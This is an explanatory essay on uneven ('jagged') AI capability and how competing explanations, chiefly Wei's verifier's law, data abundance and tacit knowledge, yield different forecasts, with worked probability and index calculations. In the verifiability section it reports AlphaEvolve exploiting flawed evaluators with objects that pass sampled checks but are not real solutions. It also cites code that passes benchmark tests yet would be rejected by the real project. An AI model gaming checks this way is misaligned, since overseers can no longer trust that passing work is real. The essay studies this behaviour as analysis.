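# How rival explanations of uneven AI capability lead to different forecasts

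## What uneven AI capability is, and how an explanation becomes a forecast

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do very well on some tasks and badly on others that people find no harder. Much of the literature calls this uneven capability "jagged". Ethan Mollick, a management professor, and his co-authors coined the phrase "jagged frontier" in 2023. They wanted a name for strengths and weaknesses that did not match human intuitions of difficulty, as he recalls in *The Shape of AI*, on One Useful Thing. Researchers and commentators have since offered several explanations, each of which implies a different forecast of which work AI will take on next.

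In 2021, an OpenAI model scored 55% on a test of grade-school sums, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. By October 2026, Mint reported, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems and then several hundred other open questions in mathematics.

That result contrasts with performance on a test that Google DeepMind built with the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026), from the Polish technology site Spider's Web, describes the test. Experts from 83 occupations helped to prepare its 200 tasks, each of which would take an experienced specialist three to eight hours. In one task, the model gets the plans, sections and elevations of a five-storey building and has to find where the doors and windows disagree. The best model,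 Claude Fable 5.2, scored 56.6% on the hardest criteria. This is the average weighted share of requirements met, not the share of tasks completed correctly. A competent architect can check a set of drawings, but very few people of any profession could have done the mathematics.

The weak spots have also changed. In November, Mollick called Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI" in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, and thought its gaps were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, complained in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Models still make some simple errors, too. Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the leader scored 92.4% on a Google DeepMind exam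 that measures how often a model gets easy questions right every time.

### The two stages of training

Most explanations of the unevenness appeal to how developers make these models. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns from recorded text by guessing the next word of a passage, and training adjusts it to improve its guesses over a vast number of passages. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, illustrates this with the sliding-tile puzzle, in which the player puts the numbers 1 to 15 in order. He writes each solved game as a "sentence" in a language of 17 symbols. The first 16 symbols in the sentence describe the starting board, and each symbol after that gives the next tile moved. A model that learns to guess the next symbol is guessing the next move, and any ability it gains comes from games already solved.

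The later stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the attempts that score well. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) that at the start of 2025 developers refined pretrained models in two steps, using example answers and human preferences. During that year they added RL from verifiable rewards, where an automatic check such as a test suite or an answer key supplies the score. Karpathy writes that models trained this way start to break problems into intermediate calculations and go back and forth to work them out, without being shown how (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

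Pretraining needs records of people doing a task. RL needs a way to score the model's attempts, and a developer willing to pay for them and build the training environment.

### Five explanations and one success that fits them all

The five explanations that this leads to are:

- Verifiability: models improve fastest where someone can judge an attempt right or wrong cheaply, quickly and reliably, because RL then has a score to work with.
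- Data abundance: models are strong where a great deal of recorded human work exists for them to learn from.
- Tacit knowledge: models are weak where the skill is one that people have but do not, or cannot fully, put into words.
- Task horizon: what counts is how long a task takes a skilled person, so that models manage short tasks in any field and fail at long ones, with the limit lengthening year by year.
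- Commercial effort: capability goes where developers put their money, staff and training environments.

There are other explanations besides these five. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, covers some of the same ground in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, and also discusses settings where an adversary is trying to make the system fail and work that needs a body. Mollick emphasizes memory, since the models he describes do not permanently learn from the tasks they do. But the five are the most useful for forecasting the order in which AI will become able to do desk work, laboratory work and research.

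Software is where AI has advanced most visibly in everyday work, but this progress is almost no help in choosing among the rival explanations, because each of them would have led a forecaster in 2023 to expect it. Code is checkable, since programs run or crash and tests pass or fail. It is also well documented. Toner calls a code base the ideal case because it is text that a user can paste straight into a model. She contrasts it with a colleague's job of managing grants through several clumsy portals, and says half of that job is knowing whom to ask. Researchers can measure the length of programming jobs in human hours, and they have based their time-horizon measurements largely on such jobs. Code is also Karpathy's example of a domain with enough economic value that laboratories build extra training environments for it.

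### The baseline: models simply improve together

A simpler explanation than any of the five is that a new model may just be better than the last one at nearly everything. If so, the sensible forecast for any domain is that performance there will improve along with the rest. Each of the five explanations is useful only if it predicts more accurately than that forecast.

Decent evidence supports the baseline. The research group Epoch AI took 17 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and measured how similarly each pair ranked the models. It used the Spearman rank correlation, where 1 means the same order on both tests and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (Epoch AI's method note counts 15 benchmarks and swaps the last two figures, though the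 rest of its text supports the order given here.) A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as a second coding test would.

Some of this agreement comes from the long period the benchmarks cover. The models that share one long-running benchmark range from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will come out in the same order on almost any test. Rankings on a benchmark that covers only recent models can differ more from those on other benchmarks. Some pairs of benchmarks are also compared on as few as five shared models. Finally, benchmarks exist only for work that somebody has found a way to mark, so high agreement among them is little evidence about work that nobody knows how to mark, which is where the verifiability explanation forecasts trouble.

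Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal-component analysis to the data, looking for the few weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation. The first component, which corresponds to the baseline, captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive, from 0.30 on a test of PhD-level science questions to 0.19 on the hardest tier of a research mathematics test. The second component was of borderline significance. Skill at agentic work, such as operating a computer, raised a model's score on it, while skill at vision and advanced mathematics lowered it. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the paper calls it "Claudiness".

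Epoch AI's post offers two readings of the large first component. In a "deep" world there is one underlying ability, and a developer who raises it improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers with many customers work on all of them at once. Both worlds would produce much the same scores. The author takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. Like the post, I consider this suggestive at most, but the distinction matters for forecasts. If the deep reading is right, neglected domains will improve through transfer (improvement on tasks outside the training), whereas if the contingent reading is right, they will improve only when developers work on them.

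None of this conflicts with uneven capability, because a rank correlation compares models with one another and unevenness compares them with people. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, give a way to measure the second thing. For each task they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

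z = (x − μ) / σ

They define a "jaggedness index" as the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across tasks, capping each z-score at a limit such as plus or minus 3 so that one extreme result doesn't dominate. A model scores 0 if it beats people, or trails them, by the same margin on every task.

Their worked example uses two Google models of 2025, a competition mathematics test and a set of visual puzzles.

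| | Human average | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z | Gemini 3 Pro | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 6.24 | 13.20 | +1.99 | 14.25 | +2.29 |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 64.2% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | +0.47 |

Both tests rank the newer model higher, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored in about the top 3% of people in mathematics and the bottom 16% on the puzzles. The index fell from 1.50 to 0.91 between the two models, so the profile became smoother. Two tasks are far too few to judge any model, and Morris and colleagues present them only as an illustration. The researchers describe the mathematics average as that of experts but the puzzle average only as human, so the gap between the two results would probably be larger if both were measured against ordinary adults.

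### What a result is worth

An explanation becomes a forecast when someone who holds it commits to a number in advance: the chance that a named score will pass a named level by a named date. Once two people have done that, the result has a measurable value as evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under one explanation divided by its probability under the other, and the rule for using it is short:

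new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Someone who explains uneven capability by verifiability might give a 0.95 probability that next year's best model will beat this year's on a fresh set of programming tasks, while someone who explains it by data abundance might give 0.90. If next year's model does win, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. A reader who thought the two explanations equally likely would then put the verifiability explanation at 51%, so the result gives almost no evidence for choosing between them.

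For the building plans, the question is whether the best score on the hardest criteria of the Google DeepMind test will pass 85% by the end of 2027. The probabilities here are again invented. Someone who favors the commercial-effort explanation might say 0.8, because a leading developer built the test and its rivals appear in the same public ranking. Someone who favors the tacit-knowledge explanation might say 0.3, because people learn to read drawings by working beside colleagues. A yes then gives a ratio of about 2.7 and moves the even-handed reader to 73% for commercial effort. Moving opinion that far would take about eighteen independent results of the software kind.

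A no on the building plans also shifts the odds, with a ratio of 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29, which multiplies the odds on tacit knowledge by 3.5. A no on software would halve the odds on verifiability, but both explanations make that answer very unlikely, so a question of that kind provides little information on average (statisticians call this average the expected information gain).

The baseline needs a probability too. Suppose someone who only extrapolates general progress gives the building-plan result a probability of 0.6. A yes then favours commercial effort over the baseline by a factor of only 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.3. A result can therefore count strongly against a rival explanation and still be weak evidence for anything beyond "models get better".

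### Karpathy's product

Combining the explanations is tempting, and the best-known attempt is a formula in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), the write-up of a talk to start-up founders that April:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

Because the factors are multiplied, one factor near zero holds a domain back whatever the others are. If each factor is scored from 0 to 1, a domain with 0.9 on three factors and 0.05 on the fourth has a product of about 0.04, while a domain with 0.5 on all four has 0.06. If the factors were averaged instead, the first domain would be ahead, 0.69 to 0.50. Multiplication also implies that supplying the missing factor should produce a leap. Raising the 0.05 to 0.5 increases the product tenfold, but raises the average only from 0.69 to 0.80. Karpathy follows this logic when he advises founders to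 look for valuable, checkable domains that the big laboratories have not yet trained on.

The formula's authority is uncertain. Karpathy says that an AI system wrote the summary in which it appears, and that he read the text and thought it fine. In the transcript of the talk he says only that the pattern is some combination of "verifiable" plus "labs care". In a post on X, Karpathy (2026) attributed the pattern to verifiability and economics, because laboratories choose what to include in RL based on revenue, and added that he was still not fully satisfied. He was trying to explain how one system can restructure a 100,000-line code base and also tell someone to walk to the car wash to wash the car.

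The formula omits task length and includes tacit knowledge only as a lack of data. None of its four factors has a unit or a scoring procedure, so anyone can explain away a surprise by deciding that one of them must have been low all along. Multiplying economic value by training attention also counts the same thing twice, since Karpathy says the first is the reason for the second.

His chess example illustrates this last difficulty. Chess play improved sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and some people read that as general progress, the baseline explanation. Karpathy attributes it to a large amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI chose to add to pretraining. But chess skill has almost no commercial value in a chatbot, and if economic value is one of the factors multiplied together, a value near zero should have kept the result near zero. If he is right about the cause, economic value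 is only the usual reason for paying attention to a domain, and models can improve in a domain without it when somebody adds the data for another reason.

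## The verifiability explanation

Verifiability is the first factor in Karpathy's product, and some people think it alone accounts for most of the unevenness. The best-known advocate of this view is Jason Wei, who helped create OpenAI's o1 model and later moved to Meta, according to *Key Ideas in AI in 2025* (Kim, 2025).

In 2025 Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, pointed out that many tasks take far longer to solve than to check. A Sudoku takes a lot of trial and error, but anyone can confirm a finished grid. Engineers need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while a layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five properties:

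- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalable to verify: a developer can check many solutions at the same time.
- Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

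Karpathy reaches a similar view from the history of computing. *Verifiability* argues that a forecaster in the 1980s who wanted to know which jobs computers would take should have asked whether someone could write down the rules of the job, as with typing or bookkeeping. Karpathy argues that forecasters should now ask whether an AI can practise the job. Practice requires an environment that is resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each attempt.

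Karpathy's and Wei's lists overlap heavily, but only Karpathy's includes resetting. A salesperson who loses a customer can't rerun the same conversation, however clear the loss is. Karpathy leaves out objective truth, although automating a reward requires first deciding what to reward.

### How a check becomes a skill

The model attempts a problem many times, and the attempts differ because it chooses its words partly at random. A program then scores each attempt, for example by running the model's code against a set of tests. Training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. The process repeats over a great many problems.

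In a simple version of the method, the strength of each adjustment is the attempt's score minus the average score. Suppose a model solves a problem in 3 of 10 attempts. The average is 0.3, so each success gets an adjustment of +0.7 and each failure one of −0.3. If all ten attempts fail or all ten succeed, every score equals the average, so every adjustment is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. A check is therefore useful only on problems where some attempts score better than others.

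A check's speed and scale determine how many attempts it can score. A two-second check running on 1,000 processors can score about 43 million attempts a day, while a specialist who needs 20 minutes per attempt can score 24 in an eight-hour day. Noise makes each score less reliable. If a check gives the wrong verdict a fifth of the time, a correct attempt scores 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so the difference that training relies on shrinks from 1 to 0.6.

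Disagreement between people limits how accurate a check can be. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses the symbol δᵤ for the irreducible part of this disagreement. If δᵤ is above zero, no fixed check can be perfectly accurate, and a score based on human preferences depends on who gave it.

Karpathy thinks models can improve at uncheckable tasks in only two ways. They can imitate examples, which he considers a weaker method, or they can generalize from what they learned elsewhere, which he says one can only hope will happen.

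### Checking while the model works on one problem

RL needs a way to check answers only during training. Yegon Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, contrasts this with problems that a system can check while it is working on them. A developer can score attempts at old competition problems with the answer key. A user with a new problem has no key, and checking a bare answer is then almost as hard as finding it, so the model depends on methods that carry over from training. But when a coding task comes with its own tests, a system can generate solutions until one passes, without further training.

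Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works in the second way. As Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, the user supplies an evaluator, a program that runs a candidate program and returns a number. AlphaEvolve starts with a few simple programs. A language model rewrites the better ones, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the best of them go into the next round. In the setting that the researchers used most, each candidate is a search method and gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it can. One slow call to the language model can thus start a search through millions of possibilities that uses little compute. The language model never changes. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), which uses a similar system, notes that the discovery process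 takes place entirely at inference time, meaning while the finished model is in use.

Wei's example of a problem for AlphaEvolve is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one. This problem has all five of his properties, and it doesn't matter if the system "overfits" to it, because nobody needs the method to work on any other problem.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported trials on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system matched the best known solution in roughly 75% of them and improved on it in 20%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described uses outside mathematics. In one, the system improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. These are the company's own figures.

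Georgiev and colleagues give a fuller picture because they also reported the failures among their 67 problems. On one inequality, many runs with a cheap language model beat the published bound for a few dollars, which supports Wei's view that a good check can compensate for many other shortcomings. But the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions in a harder problem. Users with expertise in a problem always got better results than users without it. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had failed to find a construction of a certain size, but it found several after the researchers told it only that one was possible.

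Overall, they judge that AlphaEvolve excels at finding results that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. They also chose mostly problems that they could express as a score. AlphaEvolve is therefore good evidence that a check helps, but it can't show how much the lack of one holds a field back.

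### An index of trainable work

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, extended the idea to the whole US economy. Their RL Feasibility Index covers 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations from the O\*NET database. For each task, they asked a language model how feasible it would be to build an environment in which AI could learn the task by RL.

The language model first checks whether a task requires a body. Tasks that do, such as laying stone, receive an index of 0, and they made up 43.9% of the scored tasks. The model then scores every other task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, where 10 is ideal for RL. The table shows the average scores for those other tasks.

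| Dimension | What a high score means | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Verification method | A program can settle whether the result is right | 5.2 |
| Simulability | A computer can reproduce the setting cheaply | 5.6 |
| Observability | The relevant information is in structured digital form | 5.8 |
| Task variability | One instance of the task is much like the next | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | The task needs few decisions in sequence | 5.4 |
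| Feedback density | Signals about performance are frequent and specific | 5.9 |
| Tool accessibility | Software can do the task without a graphical interface | 6.6 |
| Output tangibility | The task produces something that can stand on its own for grading | 6.6 |

The formula for the index is:

index = (mean score − 1) / 9 × 100

The eight averages add up to 45.5, so their mean is about 5.69. Subtracting 1, dividing by 9 and multiplying by 100 gives an index of about 52 for an average desk task. An occupation's index is the average over its tasks, weighted by importance. A job made up of one such desk task and one equally important physical task would score 26.

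Unsurprisingly, data entry keyers score highest at 76, just ahead of proofreaders and payroll clerks, and 47 occupations score zero. The index is more informative where it differs from older measures of exposure to AI, especially that of Eloundou and colleagues, who asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. Power plant operators, railroad conductors and air traffic controllers score low on that measure and high on the RL index. They do little writing, but their work has verifiable outcomes and instruments that give immediate feedback. Musicians, chief executives and microbiologists show the reverse pattern.

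Across all occupations the two measures correlate at 0.91, mostly because both rate physical work low. Among tasks that pass the gate, the correlation falls to 0.38, and to −0.10 when human raters supply the scores for the older measure. The microbiologists are a weaker example than they first appear, because much of their low score comes from laboratory work that fails the gate. With physical tasks removed, occupations such as physicists, editors and writers rank high on the older measure and low on the index. They are better examples of work where a model saves time but nobody can easily check or simulate the result.

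Verification makes up only an eighth of the index. A task with the lowest possible score for verification and perfect scores for everything else would have a mean of 8.875 and an index of 87.5, above every occupation in the ranking. Under Karpathy's multiplication, the same task would score close to zero. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights as a way to avoid arbitrary choices, but they also describe a simulable environment as a prerequisite for RL, which seems inconsistent with averaging it with seven other scores. Such extreme cases are probably rare, since the dimensions mostly rise and fall together. Still, mental health counselors rank slightly above the median occupation on the index, even though the researchers use psychotherapy as their example of work that is hard to verify.

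Language models did all of the scoring. Gemini 3.8 Flash produced the main results, and two other models ranked occupations almost identically, with correlations of about 0.97. The ranking is therefore stable, but the models could share the same mistakes. They also had to count methods that are plausible within five years, so the scores already include a forecast of AI progress. A high index means that a developer could feasibly train AI on a task, not that anyone has done so or that the training worked. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink leave comparison with actual automation to later research.

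### What the explanation forecasts

Wei predicts that any solvable problem with all five properties "will be solved in the next few years". Karpathy expects AI to improve rapidly on checkable tasks, possibly surpassing the best human experts, but to lag on creative and strategic work and on tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) applies similar reasoning to science. Systems like AlphaEvolve can work only in fields that have an evaluator, and complex biology, clinical medicine and social science often lack a cheap, clear one.

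The index also implies that AI could learn control-room work sooner than the scarcity of text about it suggests, a forecast that few other approaches would produce. Someone who explains uneven capability by how much data is available would have less reason to expect this, unless the plants' own records turn out to be plentiful.

The explanation also implies that models should improve faster in a field after someone builds a good check for it, and that within a field they should improve faster at what the check covers than at what it misses. In programming, for example, *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that many code changes that pass the tests of the SWE-bench benchmark would not be accepted into the real project. If the gap between passing the tests and being accepted persists while test scores keep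 rising, that would support the verifiability explanation over the baseline, in which models improve at everything together.

Wei has made bolder forecasts. According to *AI in 2025*, a blog summary of a talk he gave at Stanford, he said that AI research could be automated by 2027, while plumbing and hairdressing would probably remain very hard to automate. The 2027 date doesn't follow from verifier's law alone, because research includes decisions about what is worth studying, and nobody can check those decisions in a few seconds.

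### Checks that people build

Wei stresses that people can make a task more verifiable by preparing in advance. Competition problems are trivial to check with an answer key, and programming exercises are easy to check with thorough tests. Developers can take advantage of this, but it also makes the explanation harder to refute. If AI unexpectedly becomes good at legal drafting, a defender can reply that somebody wrote a rubric, and if it doesn't, that the rubric was too noisy. Since the explanation would fit both results equally well, neither would be evidence for it.

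The best reply is that building a check takes time and money, and an observer can record both. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours on average to set up a problem for AlphaEvolve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studied experts using the same system, found that they spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. This may be because a well-known open problem usually comes with its objective already stated, while new research often doesn't. If so, whether someone can build a check matters less for forecasting than whether one exists yet and how much time and money it would take to build. A defender of the explanation who answers those questions before the results come in makes a forecast that the results could prove wrong.

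A second difficulty is that a task can look uncheckable simply because models are still bad at it. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* asked 12 models to reproduce a 2018 experiment in which two programs debate the identity of a handwritten digit by revealing a few of its pixels to a judge. It listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and counted how many each attempt met. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when judged as pass or fail, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, and all three GPT-5.6 attempts succeeded.

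The author concludes that the attempts in 2023 were so poor that no check could have distinguished between them, so people could have mistaken a limit of the models for a limit of the task. This fits how RL works, since a model learns nothing from ten equally bad attempts. A forecaster who sorted tasks into checkable and uncheckable in 2023 would therefore probably have put this one in the wrong group. However, the evidence is a single task with one person's list of requirements. The steady improvement also fits the baseline just as well, because the post does not show that training on any such check caused it.

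### Tasks that a check does not unlock

Alperen Keles, whose earlier writing on verifiability Wei recommends, offers splitting a large number into its prime factors as a counterexample. The task is perfectly verifiable, since anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors together. Yet Keles sees no reason to think that practice would make a model good at it, because a wrong answer doesn't show how wrong it is. He overstates the difficulty when he says that nobody has found anything essentially better than trial and error. Mathematicians have much faster methods, though none is fast enough for the very large numbers used in cryptography. He proposes replacing verifiability with "verifiable progress", which means that comparing two attempts shows which is closer to correct.

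Wei's fifth property, continuous reward, covers part of this. He adds that a developer can turn pass-or-fail checks into a continuous score by averaging over many examples, but if every example fails, the average is still zero. Experience with AlphaEvolve supports Keles. Georgiev and colleagues used it to look for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. They could have scored each arrangement by the number of cylinders that touch, but a score based on the distances between them led to a faster and more successful search. Continuous reward may therefore be closer to a requirement than its place at the end of Wei's list suggests.

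Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit flaws in its evaluators. When a program checked a condition only at selected points, for instance, the system sometimes found an object that passed at those points but was not a real solution. Wei could correctly answer that such a check fails his low-noise property, but people often learn that a check is faulty only after a system has exploited it.

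Some tasks are no easier to check than to do. Wei's examples include adding two 900-digit numbers, fact-checking an essay, and testing whether a diet of bison and broccoli is good for people, which would take years. Developers would therefore like to use language models as checkers, but *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models check most accurately on the tasks they can already solve. Tasks such as Sudoku were easier for the models to check than to solve, but checking had no comparable advantage for matrix multiplication. So when no program or answer key can check the work, a model used as a checker may be least accurate on the tasks where the model being checked most needs help. Defenders can fairly reply that verifier's law already predicts slow progress on such tasks, and that an ordinary computer can check sums and matrix products perfectly even when a language model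 can't.

### Proportional to what?

Wei says that ease of training is proportional to verifiability but gives no unit for either. Ease of training could mean money, computing power or the number of attempts a model needs. Wei gives the five components of verifiability no weights, so there is no way to tell whether a quick but noisy check, such as counting clicks, is better than a slow but reliable one, such as a clinical trial. Some components have natural measures, including seconds per check, the rate of wrong verdicts and the disagreement δᵤ. The RL Feasibility Index combines its components into one number, but the ratings are opinions, and nobody has yet shown that a higher score means faster progress.

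Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, found a similar problem in the claim that AI ability grows with computing power. They accept that one version is testable, because it states how error rates should fall. They reject the version in which new abilities emerge unexpectedly, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. Verifier's law is more testable than the second version, because it specifies a class of tasks and Wei has attached a rough date. Its main loophole is the word "solvable", because if a perfectly checkable problem is still open in 2030, a defender can say that no solution was within reach. A fair test would use checkable tasks that skilled people already do well, since those are known to be solvable.

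## The data-abundance and tacit-knowledge explanations

Verifier's law concerns the later stage of training, while the data-abundance and tacit-knowledge explanations start from pretraining. The latter two both imply that what people have recorded limits what a model can do. They lead to the same forecast for a lot of work, but their forecasts differ when somebody starts recording more.

### Filling in between known answers

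In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, University of Toronto economist Gans (2026) models coverage mathematically. He places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task has one correct answer, a number, so the correct answers form a curve. The curve is a Brownian motion, a jagged random path in which the answers to two tasks a distance d apart differ by a random amount with mean zero and variance d. Neighboring tasks therefore tend to have similar answers, while the answers to distant tasks may be very different.

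The AI system has the correct answer at scattered points. For a task between two of them, it draws a straight line from one known answer to the next and reads off the value, which is the best guess possible from those points. If the known points are a and b, the expected squared error at task x is:

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error variance is zero at either known point and largest in the middle. For points a distance d apart, the variance at the midpoint is (d/2)(d/2)/d, or d/4. Either known point alone would leave a variance of d/2 there, and averaging two independent estimates of equal quality halves the variance.

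If the known points are 8 units apart, the squared error at the midpoint is 2. With ten times as many points, the gap shrinks to 0.8 and the squared error to 0.2. The typical error is the square root of this, so it falls only from about 1.4 to 0.45.

Gans scatters the points at random with an average density λ, so some gaps are much longer than others, and the long gaps contain more of the tasks. He compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but 80% of the walk is on long spans, so the average length of the span a walker is on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 meters. With randomly scattered points, a randomly chosen task falls in a gap of average length 2/λ, twice the average length of all gaps. The mean error across a gap of length X is X/6, so the expected error on a random task is 1/(3λ).

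Doubling λ halves that error, and adding points never increases the expected error on any task. But the gaps still vary just as much relative to their average length. If the spans shrink to 1 and 4 meters, the walker still spends 80% of the time on the long ones. An AI system could therefore improve steadily on average and stay just as uneven in relative terms.

In this basic version, the density λ is the same everywhere, so weak spots occur at random. The data-abundance explanation needs λ to differ between fields, which Gans mentions as an extension. A field with a hundredth of the density would then have a hundred times the error. The model also implies that AI will be used later for high-stakes work. A user who can't see where the gaps are and tolerates an error of q should rely on the system only once 3λq reaches 1, so work that tolerates a tenth of the error needs ten times the density.

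The model is weaker as evidence that data is what matters. Gans lets λ stand for anything that makes coverage denser, including larger models and better retrieval, so the same mathematics could support the baseline explanation. The model also assumes that the right answer varies equally between similar tasks in every field. If it varied four times as much in one field, that field would need four times as many points for the same accuracy, so a forecaster would have to measure this variation as well as the field's data.

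### When the work itself produces the data

Gans takes coverage as given. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, ask where the data comes from, and their answer is that work produces it. In their model of the economy, each unit of a task that a person or a machine completes adds to a stock of data about that task, and the stock never wears out. The productivity of AI at the task is:

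productivity = f × D^η

Here D is the stock of data, f is how well the task turns data into performance, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly returns diminish. A person's productivity stays fixed. Firms give each task to AI or a person, whichever is cheaper, so people keep the tasks where data is scarce.

The formula has some empirical basis. Researchers have found that language models' errors fall predictably as training data grows, provided the model is large enough to use the data. Farboodi and colleagues add that the computing power behind leading models has grown by a factor of four to five each year, much faster than the supply of data, so data increasingly limits their performance. They treat productivity as the reciprocal of error, which they admit is a substantial assumption.

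The two models differ on how much additional data raises productivity. With η at 0.2, the value in Farboodi and colleagues' simulations, ten times the data raises productivity by a factor of only about 1.6, and doubling productivity takes 32 times the data. If productivity is the reciprocal of error in Gans's model as well, ten times the data raises it tenfold. Anyone forecasting from data abundance has to choose between these rates, or estimate one, before predicting when anything will happen.

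Once AI is the cheaper way to do a task, the economy does more of it, which produces more data and makes AI better at it. Whether this loop spreads to other tasks depends on how easily more of one task can replace less of another. If tasks are poor substitutes, the economy still needs the data-poor ones, which draws machines into them, and AI eventually does nearly everything. If tasks are very good substitutes and differ enough in how well they use data, investment concentrates in the data-rich ones and some work stays with people permanently.

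Even when AI ends up doing nearly all tasks, it takes over the last of them slowly. The share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. If η is 0.2, the exponent is −0.25, so halving the remaining share takes fifteen times as long as the process has already run. This result assumes a fixed stock of machines. In a version where households invest in more machines and all tasks are alike, automation is complete within a finite time.

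Data from one task can also help with another. Farboodi and colleagues expect training on emails to help with advertising copy, but not with proofs or driving. They model a data-rich core, such as software, whose tasks are strongly linked to each other and weakly linked to the rest of the economy. Even weak links eventually lead to full automation if data can reach every task through some chain of other tasks. But strengthening the links inside the core can delay automation outside it, because machines become more valuable in the core. This is the opposite of what the baseline implies about how fast progress in an area like software affects the rest of the economy.

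Farboodi and colleagues suggest that tasks with easily checked results may accumulate data faster. This makes their model more general, but it also merges data abundance with verifiability. The overlap complicates explanations of the open mathematical problems that, by Mint's account, an OpenAI model solved in 2026. Nobody had recorded a solution, so a defender of data abundance must argue either that dense records of related mathematics were enough or that the model's own scored attempts count as data. The second argument restates the verifiability explanation. The same problem arises on a small scale in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026), where robots learned about as well from their own attempts as from human demonstrations, but only after a checker had selected the attempts to learn from. The two explanations are distinct only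 if data abundance means recorded human work, as it does here.

Defined that way, data abundance still explains some cases more easily than verifiability and commercial effort do. One is the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, if Karpathy is right that someone added chess games to the training data.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The tacit-knowledge explanation goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi's standard example, which he explained in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), is riding a bicycle. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to describe how, and she may ride well while holding a wrong theory of how she does it. She relies on many small movements while attending to the ride as a whole, and she would ride worse if she attended to the movements themselves.

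Polanyi thought the same was true of intellectual skills. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but he considered this knowledge useless until the student had learned to apply it at the bedside. Similarly, any description of a person's face fits millions of others, yet an acquaintance can recognize it at a glance.

In 2014 the economist David Autor named this "Polanyi's paradox" and used it to explain which jobs computers had taken. A conventional program needs someone to spell out every step. Computers therefore took over work with steps that people could state, such as bookkeeping and routine clerical jobs, much of it in the middle of the pay scale. They left work that depends on judgment, persuasion or flexible movement, which is common among managers and professionals at the top and cleaners and waiters at the bottom. Karpathy's question for a 1980s forecaster, whether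 anyone could write down the rules of the job, is the same test.

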